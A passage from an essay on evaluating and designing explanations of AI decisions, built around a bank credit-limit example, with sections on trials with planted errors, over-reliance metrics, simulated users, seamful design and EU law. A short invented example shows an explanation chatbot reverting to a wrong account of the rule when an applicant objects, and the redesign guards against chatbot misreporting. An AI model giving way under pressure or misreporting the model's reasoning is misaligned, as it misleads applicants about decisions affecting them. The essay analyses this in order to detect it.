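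A conversation can go wrong in more places. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that chooses an explanation tool, runs it and puts the result into words. They scored the choice of tool and the wording separately. The chatbot chose the right tool for 86% to 96% of questions, depending on the dataset, and its wording matched the tool's output in 93.6% of answers on one topic and 91.5% on another. If each answer had an independent 91.5% chance of matching, only about 64% of five-answer conversations would have no mismatches. Nguyen and colleagues stress that neither score measures whether the tool's output accurately reflected the model.

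Satisfaction ratings measure whether people like an explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best ages to claim US Social Security, the state pension. One group practised with useful explanations, for example that people with long lives should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group got empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. The useful explanations led to better choices in a later test, but the two groups' satisfaction with the AI agent was within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

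A single rating at the end of a conversation is even harder to interpret. An applicant might give a high rating because the chatbot cleared up a misunderstanding, or because it gave way when they argued.

Simulation tests measure how well people can predict what a model will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies this kind of test to language models that justify their yes-or-no answers. Such tests come closer to measuring understanding, but the choice of cases matters. If a bank refuses 90% of applicants, someone who always predicts a refusal will score 90% without understanding how it decides. Someone can also predict a model's answers perfectly without knowing which ones are wrong.

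With an interactive explanation, it also matters whether people can use it during the test. Nguyen and colleagues had 30 people answer questions about a diabetes model with the help of two chatbots. The participants got 92.1% right with the new chatbot and 59.0% with an older one. But the questions could be answered from the chatbots' explanations, so these scores measure how well people found information, not what they would know without the chatbot.

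### A trial with planted errors

A better trial would follow people from their first decision to a test some weeks later:

1. Assign people at random to see the AI's advice alone, with a static explanation, or with an interactive one.
2. Record each person's own decision before showing the advice.
3. Include wrong advice and wrong explanations, in every combination.
4. Save the conversations and score each turn.
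5. Take the explanations away and test people on new cases, including questions that the explanations could not answer.
6. Repeat the test later.

Including a group that sees no explanation can change a study's conclusion. In the Social Security experiment, people's choices in the test were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations and 3.05 years after empty ones, a significant difference. People who had seen no explanations were wrong by 2.87 years, which was not significantly worse than the result for useful explanations. But people who had seen useful explanations earned larger bonuses for accuracy than people who had seen none. Without the no-explanation group, Shymanski and colleagues could not have told how much of the difference between useful and empty explanations came from useful ones improving choices and how much from empty ones making them worse.

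The comparison should also control for time, because people who question a chatbot usually spend longer on the task. The group that can't ask questions should get the same amount of time to study a written explanation, preferably one that covers the same facts and warns of common misreadings.

Step 3 matters because the AI's advice and its explanation can fail separately. Suppose loan officers review the bank model's recommendations. A good response depends on both:

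| | The model used the stated reason | The model did not use the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is right | Follow it and believe the reason | Follow it but disbelieve the reason |
| The recommendation is wrong | Reject it but believe that the model used the reason | Reject it and disbelieve the reason |

The officers must therefore say, for each case, whether they would follow the recommendation and whether they think the model used the stated reason. If the trial recorded only decisions, an officer who correctly refused a risky customer but wrongly believed the model had relied on "low income" would count as a success.

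Testing both right and wrong recommendations with both true and false reasons also shows whether false reasons hide bad recommendations. If officers rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations when the reasons were true, but only 30% when they were false, the false reasons would have made the model's mistakes harder to spot. A trial that planted false reasons only beside right recommendations could not detect this effect.

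Officers also need a way to find a planted error, such as running the model on an altered case. Otherwise, their answers about the reason will be guesses. A trial with many planted errors makes people more suspicious than they would be at work, so researchers should report results for the four combinations separately, then weight them by how often each occurs in practice. They should also tell participants afterwards which explanations were false, since people can learn false lessons from them.

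To test whether people recognise an explanation's limits, researchers can offer "cannot tell from this explanation" as an answer, as Xuan and colleagues did. But someone who always chose that answer in their test would have scored 60%, so researchers should report separate scores for questions that can and can't be answered from the explanation.

### Scoring the exchange

Two conversations can end with the same correct statement but do different amounts of harm. Suppose one chatbot immediately tells our applicant that both problems need fixing, while another first says that clearing the late payment is enough and corrects itself two turns later. Scoring only the final text would rate them equally, but anyone who left the second conversation early would leave with the wrong advice. A fair score has to account for what each person had read when they stopped and how many turns it took to correct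 a false belief.

Nguyen and colleagues used some measures of this kind. They counted how often people had to repeat or rephrase a question, how often the chatbot gave no meaningful answer, and how many turns people needed for each correct answer. The last was 1.32 with the new chatbot and 2.70 with the old one. Fewer turns are not always better, because a person who accepts a wrong answer at once also has a short conversation.

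When an explanation changes, researchers should check whether it has moved closer to the model's behaviour. They can do this by working out what each version predicts for a fixed set of cases and comparing that with the model's outputs. Here is an invented conversation about the bank's rule:

| Turn | The chatbot's account of the rule | Wrong about the model in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passing either test is enough | 2 of 4 cases |
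| 2 | Only the payment record counts | 1 of 4 cases |
| 3 | The applicant must pass both tests | 0 of 4 cases |
| 4, after the applicant objects | Passing either test is enough | 2 of 4 cases |

The first two revisions are improvements. The third undoes them, although it is the one the applicant asked for and might rate highest. The model has to stay the same during this comparison. If it is retrained on users' corrections, the new model also needs testing on real outcomes that were not in its training data, such as whether customers repaid.

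The applicant's beliefs need a similar check, because the chatbot may reach the right explanation without convincing the applicant. A test right after the conversation shows only what people can remember for a few minutes. To find out whether they still avoid the old misreading, evaluators could ask them to interpret new refusal letters several weeks later, without the chatbot.

### What a two-point gain can hide

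Suppose loan officers decide 200 yes-or-no cases with advice from an AI that is right in 160 of them. One group of officers sees a static explanation and the other sees an interactive one. Anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the case right, because there are only two possible answers.

| | Static explanation | Interactive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 152 of 160 | 144 of 160 |
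| Wrong recommendations followed | 32 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Correct decisions | 152 + 8 = 160 | 144 + 20 = 164 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 50% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 10% |

The interactive explanation raises accuracy by only two percentage points, but it changes people's behaviour a good deal. Over 200 decisions, they follow 12 fewer wrong recommendations but reject eight more right ones, a net gain of four correct decisions.

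Whether the bank should want this change depends on what the mistakes cost. If rejecting a right recommendation costs more than one and a half times as much as following a wrong one, the eight extra rejections outweigh the 12 avoided errors. It also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the over-reliance and under-reliance rates stayed the same, the static explanation would produce better decisions once the AI's accuracy rose above about 86%.

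Both explanations could still be worse than no explanation. If officers who saw only the advice followed 148 right recommendations and 22 wrong ones, they would decide correctly in 166 cases, or 83%.

Counting how often people follow the AI is not enough. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the same level of reliance can produce very different accuracy. The static group followed 184 of the 200 recommendations. Its accuracy would have been 72% if all 16 rejected recommendations had been right, and 88% if all 16 had been wrong.

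People can also follow advice without relying on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice. Suppose officers in the static group were right 70% of the time on their own, whether or not the AI was right. In 12 of the 40 cases where the AI was wrong, they would have made the same mistake before seeing its advice. If they kept those 12 answers, the advice changed their minds in only 20 of the 32 cases where they followed it.

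Over-reliance is then 20 of the 28 cases in which they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, or 71%. A formula in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) divides by all cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed, including those where the AI was right. There are 76 such disagreements, so over-reliance is 26%. The same behaviour gives rates of 80%, 71% or 26% depending on the definition, so figures from different studies aren't comparable unless the studies define over-reliance the same way.

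All these definitions rely on hindsight. An officer who knows that the AI is right 80% of the time, and has no way to tell when it is wrong, does best by always following it. Their over-reliance will be 100%, but they have made no error of judgment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) objects that the usual definition mixes up how well people judge the AI's chance of being right with how well they choose given that judgment. A single over-reliance rate can't distinguish an officer who thinks the AI is nearly infallible, and needs better information about its record, from one who knows its record but ignores clear warnings in a particular case.

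Even separate rates can be too imprecise to show whether explanations help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results were compatible with anything from a 31% fall in the odds of overriding wrong advice to a 20% rise.

### When every user sees something different

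In an ordinary experiment, everyone in a group gets the same explanation. In a conversation, what people see depends on what they ask, so a trial compares two systems rather than two texts. Some people will never ask the question that leads to a planted error. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, because people who ask more questions may also be more careful or more confused. Researchers should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, and report separately how many saw the error.

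Researchers can also add a group that reads transcripts of other people's conversations. If the readers learn as much as the people who asked the questions, the benefit came from the information. If they learn less, choosing the questions probably helped. Transcripts also make it easier to plant errors, because researchers can change one answer and leave the rest alone.

### Simulated users

Language models can act as users at little cost, and could hold thousands of conversations with a chatbot before any person tried it. *ConSim* (2025) uses them in simulation tests, where they try to predict another model's outputs from its explanations. The paper presents this as an approximation that can justify later studies with people but not replace them.

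The evidence on whether simulated users behave like people is mixed. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares 14 models with human results from five studies of explanations, and finds that agreement varies with the model and the task. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate 30 participants because of signs of bias and a lack of depth, though that model is now old and newer ones may do better. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones for testing AI agents.

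In conversations about explanations, a simulated applicant may ask sensible questions that a real one would never think of, making a chatbot look better at correcting misunderstandings than it is. The simulated applicant may also not share the misreadings that the chatbot is meant to correct.

*PRISM-X* (2026) offers a useful way to check for this by running a simulation alongside a human study. In one version, simulated users ranked conversations that real people had held with four models. In the other, they ranked conversations they had held themselves. If a simulation agreed with people in the first version but not the second, researchers would know that it judged answers much as people do but didn't talk like them.

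Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a different kind of simulated user, a model trained to find the right answer from everything a person would see, including the explanation. If the explanation doesn't improve the model's answers, it may not contain the necessary information, and there is little point in testing it on people. If it does, that is much weaker evidence about whether it will help people, because they may overlook information that a trained model can use. Chen and Talwalkar therefore recommend using such simulations to choose which explanations to test on people, but not to replace those tests.

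### What trials cost

A trial with the general public need not be expensive. Xuan and colleagues calculated that they needed about 53 people in each of six groups to detect a medium-sized effect. They paid 320 participants $6.10 each, or about $1,950 in total. Following up with people weeks later would cost more, partly because some would drop out. Someone would also have to score the conversations, though language models could do part of this. In the SimXAI study, a language model and a human agreed about 90% of the time on whether an answer matched the tool's output. For one topic, they agreed only 77% of the time on whether a question depended on earlier turns.

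The main difficulty in testing explanations is recruiting experts. Chen and Talwalkar's group tested explanations with professional fraud analysts, who had to take time away from their daily work. Members of the public are easier to recruit but may respond differently. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to AI advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. A trial on the public could therefore exaggerate how much a tool would mislead doctors, or lead to safeguards that doctors don't need.

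Chen and Talwalkar propose working in stages, using tests that are easy to run to discard weak explanations, then testing only the most promising ones with the intended users. This is sensible as long as the early tests don't discard good explanations. For instance, ranking explanations by satisfaction could have kept the empty Social Security explanations and dropped better ones.

### Why fidelity tests are still necessary

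Those who put accuracy first can reply that a trial with people depends on the tests it is supposed to improve on. Researchers cannot plant false explanations among true ones unless they know which are which, and they can't learn that from people's reactions. They also need the model's actual outputs to judge whether revising an explanation improved it.

Trials with people can also miss faults that an automated test would find. Applicants rejected by a bank may understand, remember and like letters that wrongly give their income as the reason. The bank could find the error in seconds by changing the income on a set of applications and seeing that no decision changes.

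This reply is right, and it affects how to read the Lincoln Laboratory count. Suh and colleagues gave no credit for computed tests because they were asking whether researchers had shown that people understood the explanations. A paper that measures only fidelity may still be good evidence about fidelity. For a tool that lets users ask questions, it is most efficient to check fidelity first, across the questions people are likely to ask. The trial can then use only the explanations that pass, plus the deliberately false ones.

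## How to design for explanations that may be wrong

A bank can learn from testing which explanations to drop. The ones that pass will still leave things out, and some people will misread them. Designers have to decide what to show beside an explanation, what to hide, and what people can do if they disagree. Every option has drawbacks, and researchers have tested few of them on the people who would use them.

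### Showing where a system doesn't fit its setting

A map of the Wi-Fi in a house is more useful if it marks the weak spots, because people can then avoid them. Designers call showing such imperfections "seamful" design, in contrast to "seamless" design, which hides them. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea to AI and defines a seam as a mismatch between what a system's designers assumed and the conditions in which people use it.

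In their example, a lending tool rejects Ahmed, one of a bank's best customers. Nadia, the loan officer, sees nothing odd in the features the tool gives as its reasons. But the tool was last updated in 2020 and still applies a limit of three active loans. A 2021 regulation change raised the limit to five, and Ahmed has four. Even if the tool's explanation were perfectly faithful, Nadia would not know she had grounds to ask for a manual review.

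Ehsan and colleagues propose finding such mismatches in three steps:

1. Imagine breakdowns. The team asks what could go wrong, for example that loan officers accept every recommendation.
2. Trace the mismatches behind them. The team asks what it could do to *cause* the breakdown, a technique borrowed from fields such as nuclear engineering. It looks for answers at six stages, from collecting the data to maintaining the system, and writes down each mismatch as an expectation and a reality.
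3. Choose which mismatches to reveal. The team shows one only if it would help the user act on the AI's advice, contest it or adapt it to another purpose.

Our bank might imagine that it has refused a customer who would have repaid. The bank assumed that a month of high credit utilisation reflected the customer's habits, but the customer may have been moving house. Loan officers should see this mismatch because it gives them a reason to overrule the model.

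Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people in sessions that lasted 65 minutes on average. Most were researchers, designers, product managers and data scientists, and five were loan officers. Only one knew anything about seamful design beforehand, but everyone found at least one seam in the lending scenario. They found 85 in total and chose to reveal 47, of which 35 concerned the system after its release, such as conflicting reports from different credit bureaus.

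A co-design study like this can show that people are able to follow a process and what they come up with, but not that Nadia would make better decisions if she saw the results. Nobody in the study decided real applications with and without the seams, and no loan applicants took part. The participants also had help, including sample breakdowns, sample seams and a facilitator. Ehsan and colleagues describe the findings as formative, not evaluative.

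The third step is the hardest to get right. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that no system reveals everything, so designers must choose what to hide, and argues that this choice should depend on what the user is meant to do next. A bank may decide what to hide for other reasons. Participants in the seamful design study expected product teams and ethics teams to disagree about which seams to show, and some wanted the teams to settle their goals beforehand.

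Teams can also use revealing a mismatch as an excuse not to fix it. Updating the limit on active loans would help every applicant in Ahmed's position, while a notice helps only those whose loan officer reads it. Ehsan and colleagues expect teams to fix many of the seams they find and to reveal those they can't fix or can't fix yet.

### Showing what colleagues did

Nadia might also learn about the outdated limit from a colleague who had already overruled the tool because of it. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues call this social transparency in *Expanding Explainability* (2021). Beside each recommendation, the system shows who did what with earlier ones, when and why. Social transparency needs no access to the model, so it works even with systems that nobody can inspect.

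The researchers interviewed 29 people who used or developed AI systems, including eight salespeople. Each person played a seller whose AI tool recommended a price of $100 and listed the factors behind it. After choosing a price, participants saw what three invented colleagues had done, including a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer, and then chose again.

| | Before seeing colleagues' decisions | After |
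|---|---|---|
| Average price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Ehsan and colleagues take this as a sign that people had become more cautious and understood the situation better. Prices moved towards the discount and varied much less, and people were more confident in them. These changes fit equally well with everyone copying the director. Ehsan and colleagues did not design the study to measure the effect. It had no comparison group, and the scenario had no correct price, so the results cannot show whether people learned or imitated.

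Imitation is a risk. *Would I regret being different?* (2025), which reports an online experiment on the use of AI, suggests that people imitate others largely because they fear regretting a different choice. One cybersecurity worker in the interviews said that knowing a colleague had done the same "distributes the risk", which can make a decision feel safer whether or not it is a good one.

The interviewees also worried about surveillance, about having too many comments to read, and about whether busy people would write any. Showing job titles instead of names would protect privacy to some extent. The system should mark entries about older versions of the model, since entries go out of date when developers update it.

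At our bank, the most useful entry would record what happened after a colleague overruled the model. If officers had raised the limits of 20 customers with a one-month rise in utilisation, the bank could report how many repaid. It could not report this for refusals, because it never learns how a refused customer would have handled the higher limit.

### Pairing explanations that correct each other

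The simplest way to guard against misreading an explanation is to state its scope. For example, a doctor who sees why a model gave one patient a high risk of diabetes might also see a note that the explanation applies only to this patient and that glucose may not be the most important factor for others.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) argues that such disclaimers are useful but limited. An explanation leaves out too much to list in full, and someone who knows what is missing still doesn't have that information. The paper proposes adding a second explanation, chosen to correct the most likely misreading of the first.

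Suppose a feature attribution ranks cholesterol as the largest contributor to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual might show that the prediction would change with slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise. But a patient who saw only the counterfactual could conclude that blood pressure and exercise mattered most. Showing both explanations together corrects both mistakes.

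The second explanation should add something new, possibly at a different level of detail, without repeating the first or losing its connection to it. Xuan and colleagues express part of this as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y),

where H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation, I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first, and IG is what it adds. A set of decision rules and a counterfactual overlap too much, since both say which feature values lead to which output. A counterfactual and a ranking of features across all customers overlap too little, and a reader may not see how they fit together. The largest gain is therefore not the best. The formula is more of a checklist than a calculation, because H depends on things like the length and layout of an explanation, and the paper does not fix a way of measuring them.

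The 2025 paper includes no user test. In the later Explanation Navigator study, Xuan and colleagues found that stating the scope helped people and adding a second explanation helped them more.

Designers have to choose a pair of explanations that prevents the misreading in question. A counterfactual would show our applicant that fixing both problems would have raised the limit, but it wouldn't show explicitly that fixing only one achieves nothing. It would be better to pair the attributions with a list showing that the application would be refused after fixing utilisation alone, refused after fixing the payment record alone, and approved after fixing both.

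### Showing how uncertain an explanation is

Because LIME picks its altered inputs at random, two runs on the same case can produce different explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, who had fooled LIME with a biased model, offered a partial remedy called BayesLIME in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020). It fits the same kind of linear model as LIME but gives each feature's weight a credible interval, a range that contains the weight with, say, 95% probability. In one criminal-justice case, the intervals from 100 altered inputs overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000, the intervals were narrow enough to show that the defendant's sex was the most important feature.

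The method also estimates how many altered inputs a developer needs. To get a margin of about W on either side of a weight, the total is

N = 4s² / [π̄ (W/z)²],

where s² is the average squared error of the linear model, π̄ is the average weight given to the altered inputs for being close to the case, and z is 1.96 for 95% probability. Take the bank's rule, with all four combinations of the two tests equally likely and equally weighted. The best linear fit is

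g(u, p) = −0.25 + 0.5u + 0.5p,

which is wrong by 0.25 in every case, so s² is 0.0625. A margin of 0.1 takes about 96 altered inputs, and halving the margin to 0.05 takes about 384.

More sampling makes the two weights of 0.5 more certain but doesn't reduce the error of 0.25. Slack and colleagues report this second kind of uncertainty separately, as the mismatch between the explanation and the model. If a designer displayed only the credible intervals, the applicant would get a very precise number but still not have an answer to their question.

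In a study with 31 people, Slack and colleagues tested how well the explanations identified the important features, but not whether people understood the intervals. Cohen and colleagues found that showing probabilities helped with visual puzzles and did little for LSAT questions, but those probabilities described uncertainty about the AI's answer. Their experiments did not test whether people can use a measure of uncertainty about the *explanation*. Intervals are probably best kept for developers and analysts, who, unlike applicants, can respond by taking more samples or choosing another method.

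### Computing answers and recording changes

Answers to what-if questions should come from running the bank's model. The language model should only choose which calculation to run from a fixed list, as in the Navigator. This limits the system to questions that match a calculation on the list. When none matches, the system needs a way to tell the applicant so and refer them to a person, or the language model may make up an answer.

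The bank should show the input values next to the result, outside the chat, so the applicant can see whether the system tested the change they meant.

When an explanation changes, the bank should keep the old version and record what changed and why, including whether staff corrected the wording, retrained the model or reversed the decision. An applicant may have acted on the old version, and someone who spent three months paying down a card on the bank's advice needs to be able to prove what that advice was. Interviewees in the social transparency study also expected records to help with audits. But the records also document the bank's mistakes, so it may prefer to overwrite old explanations unless a regulator objects.

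### Leaving an explanation out

Sometimes it is best to show no explanation. The attributions of −0.5 are correct, but they give our applicant no information that isn't clearer in the rule itself. *Explainability Pitfalls* describes seamful explanations as hiding distracting information as well as revealing helpful information, and suggests prompting people with what-if scenarios. Loan officers could receive evidence for and against a decision, as in evaluative AI, instead of an account of the model.

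If the bank finds that its letters wrongly give low income as the reason for refusal, it should stop giving that reason at once, but the refused applicants still need the real one. The bank should also let auditors see any explanation it withholds, because banks can claim that an explanation would only confuse people in order to hide a reason they would rather not defend.

### Who has to act on a warning

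Critics object that people ignore warnings, and that a warning moves the blame to the user. Both criticisms apply to a line saying "this explanation may contain errors." It appears on right and wrong explanations alike, so it gives no reason to doubt any particular one. If an applicant acts on a wrong explanation from a bank, the bank can point to the warning.

More specific warnings worked in the Navigator study, but its participants knew they were looking for the explanation's limits. People opening a letter from their bank may skip such a warning. Participants in the seamful design study noted that knowing about a mismatch is not much use without knowing what to do about it, and they asked for a recommended action for each one.

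Blame becomes a more pressing question when designers deliberately give up some accuracy. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose "Explanatory AI", which tells users why a recommendation makes sense in their field. Where appropriate, it favors explanations that are plausible in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm. They based the design on research about explanation and on work with six nursing staff and six AI experts. However, an explanation of why a dose makes medical sense could be persuasive even if the system chose the dose for another reason. Meske and colleagues ask who is responsible when an understandable but imperfect explanation informs a serious decision.

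A reasonable rule is that whoever can check an explanation should be responsible for checking it. The bank can compare the reasons in its letters with its model in seconds, and the applicant can't do it at all, so no warning should make the applicant responsible for catching a false reason. But the applicant knows whether the bank's record of a late payment is right, so it is fair to ask them to check that, provided they can get a mistake corrected.

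### Asking a question and making an appeal

People need separate ways to question an explanation and to appeal a decision, because only an appeal asks someone with authority to change the decision. The bank can answer a question by running the model again, but this will always produce the same refusal for the applicant who moved house. In an appeal, applicants must be able to present new facts to a person who can overrule the model. That person should form a view of the new facts before seeing the model's recommendation again, or they may only repeat it. The bank also shouldn't make people argue with a chatbot before they can appeal, since people with good cases may give up too.

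Human review is expensive, and some people will appeal without good grounds. Good explanations can reduce that cost by showing people which appeals are hopeless, but they can also increase it by revealing mistakes that nobody would otherwise have challenged.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats explanation and appeal separately. Article 15 gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so a refused credit limit could well qualify.

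Article 22 generally prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a bank relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A chatbot that answers questions does not meet any of these requirements.

The EU Court of Justice clarified the right to an explanation in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell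 her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The judgment therefore requires an explanation to be faithful to what the company actually did and clear enough for the customer to use. A plausible letter that gives the wrong reason doesn't meet that requirement, and neither does publishing the algorithm. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

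Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers significant decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the affected person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and it doesn't include a right of appeal.

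Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *The National Law Review*, the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so it is uncertain whether an applicant can rely on it before then. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request for an explanation.

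### The credit screen, redesigned

The original screen gave our applicant a refusal and two attributions of −0.5. A better one would leave out the attributions, since the rule is short enough to state:

| What the applicant sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| "An automated system refused this increase." | Tells the applicant that rights concerning automated decisions may apply |
| "You need low utilisation and no recent late payment. At the moment you have neither." | Gives the rule the model actually used |
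| "Lower utilisation only: refused. No recent late payment only: refused. Both: approved." | Prevents the halfway misreading, using results computed on the model |
| "These results use today's rule and your current details. They don't guarantee a future increase." | States the scope |
| The utilisation figure and the date of the late payment, each with a button marked "This is wrong" | Lets the applicant correct the data |
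| "We look at one month's utilisation and don't know why it was high." | Reveals a mismatch that the applicant may be able to fill in |
| A box for what-if questions, with the model's output printed beside the reply | Answers further questions and exposes any misreporting by the chatbot |
| "Ask a person to review this decision", with space for documents and a date for the reply | Starts an appeal, whether or not the applicant has used the question box |
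| Earlier versions of this page, with the reason for each change | Shows what the bank said when the applicant acted |

The loan officer who handles the appeal would see a different screen, with the applicant's documents first and then the outcomes of earlier cases in which colleagues overruled the model. An applicant who proves that a house move caused the high utilisation still has a late payment on record, and would fail the rule even if the officer ignored the utilisation figure. The review can help only if the officer may set the whole rule aside, and the applicant's screen should show whether the officer has that authority before the applicant starts collecting documents.
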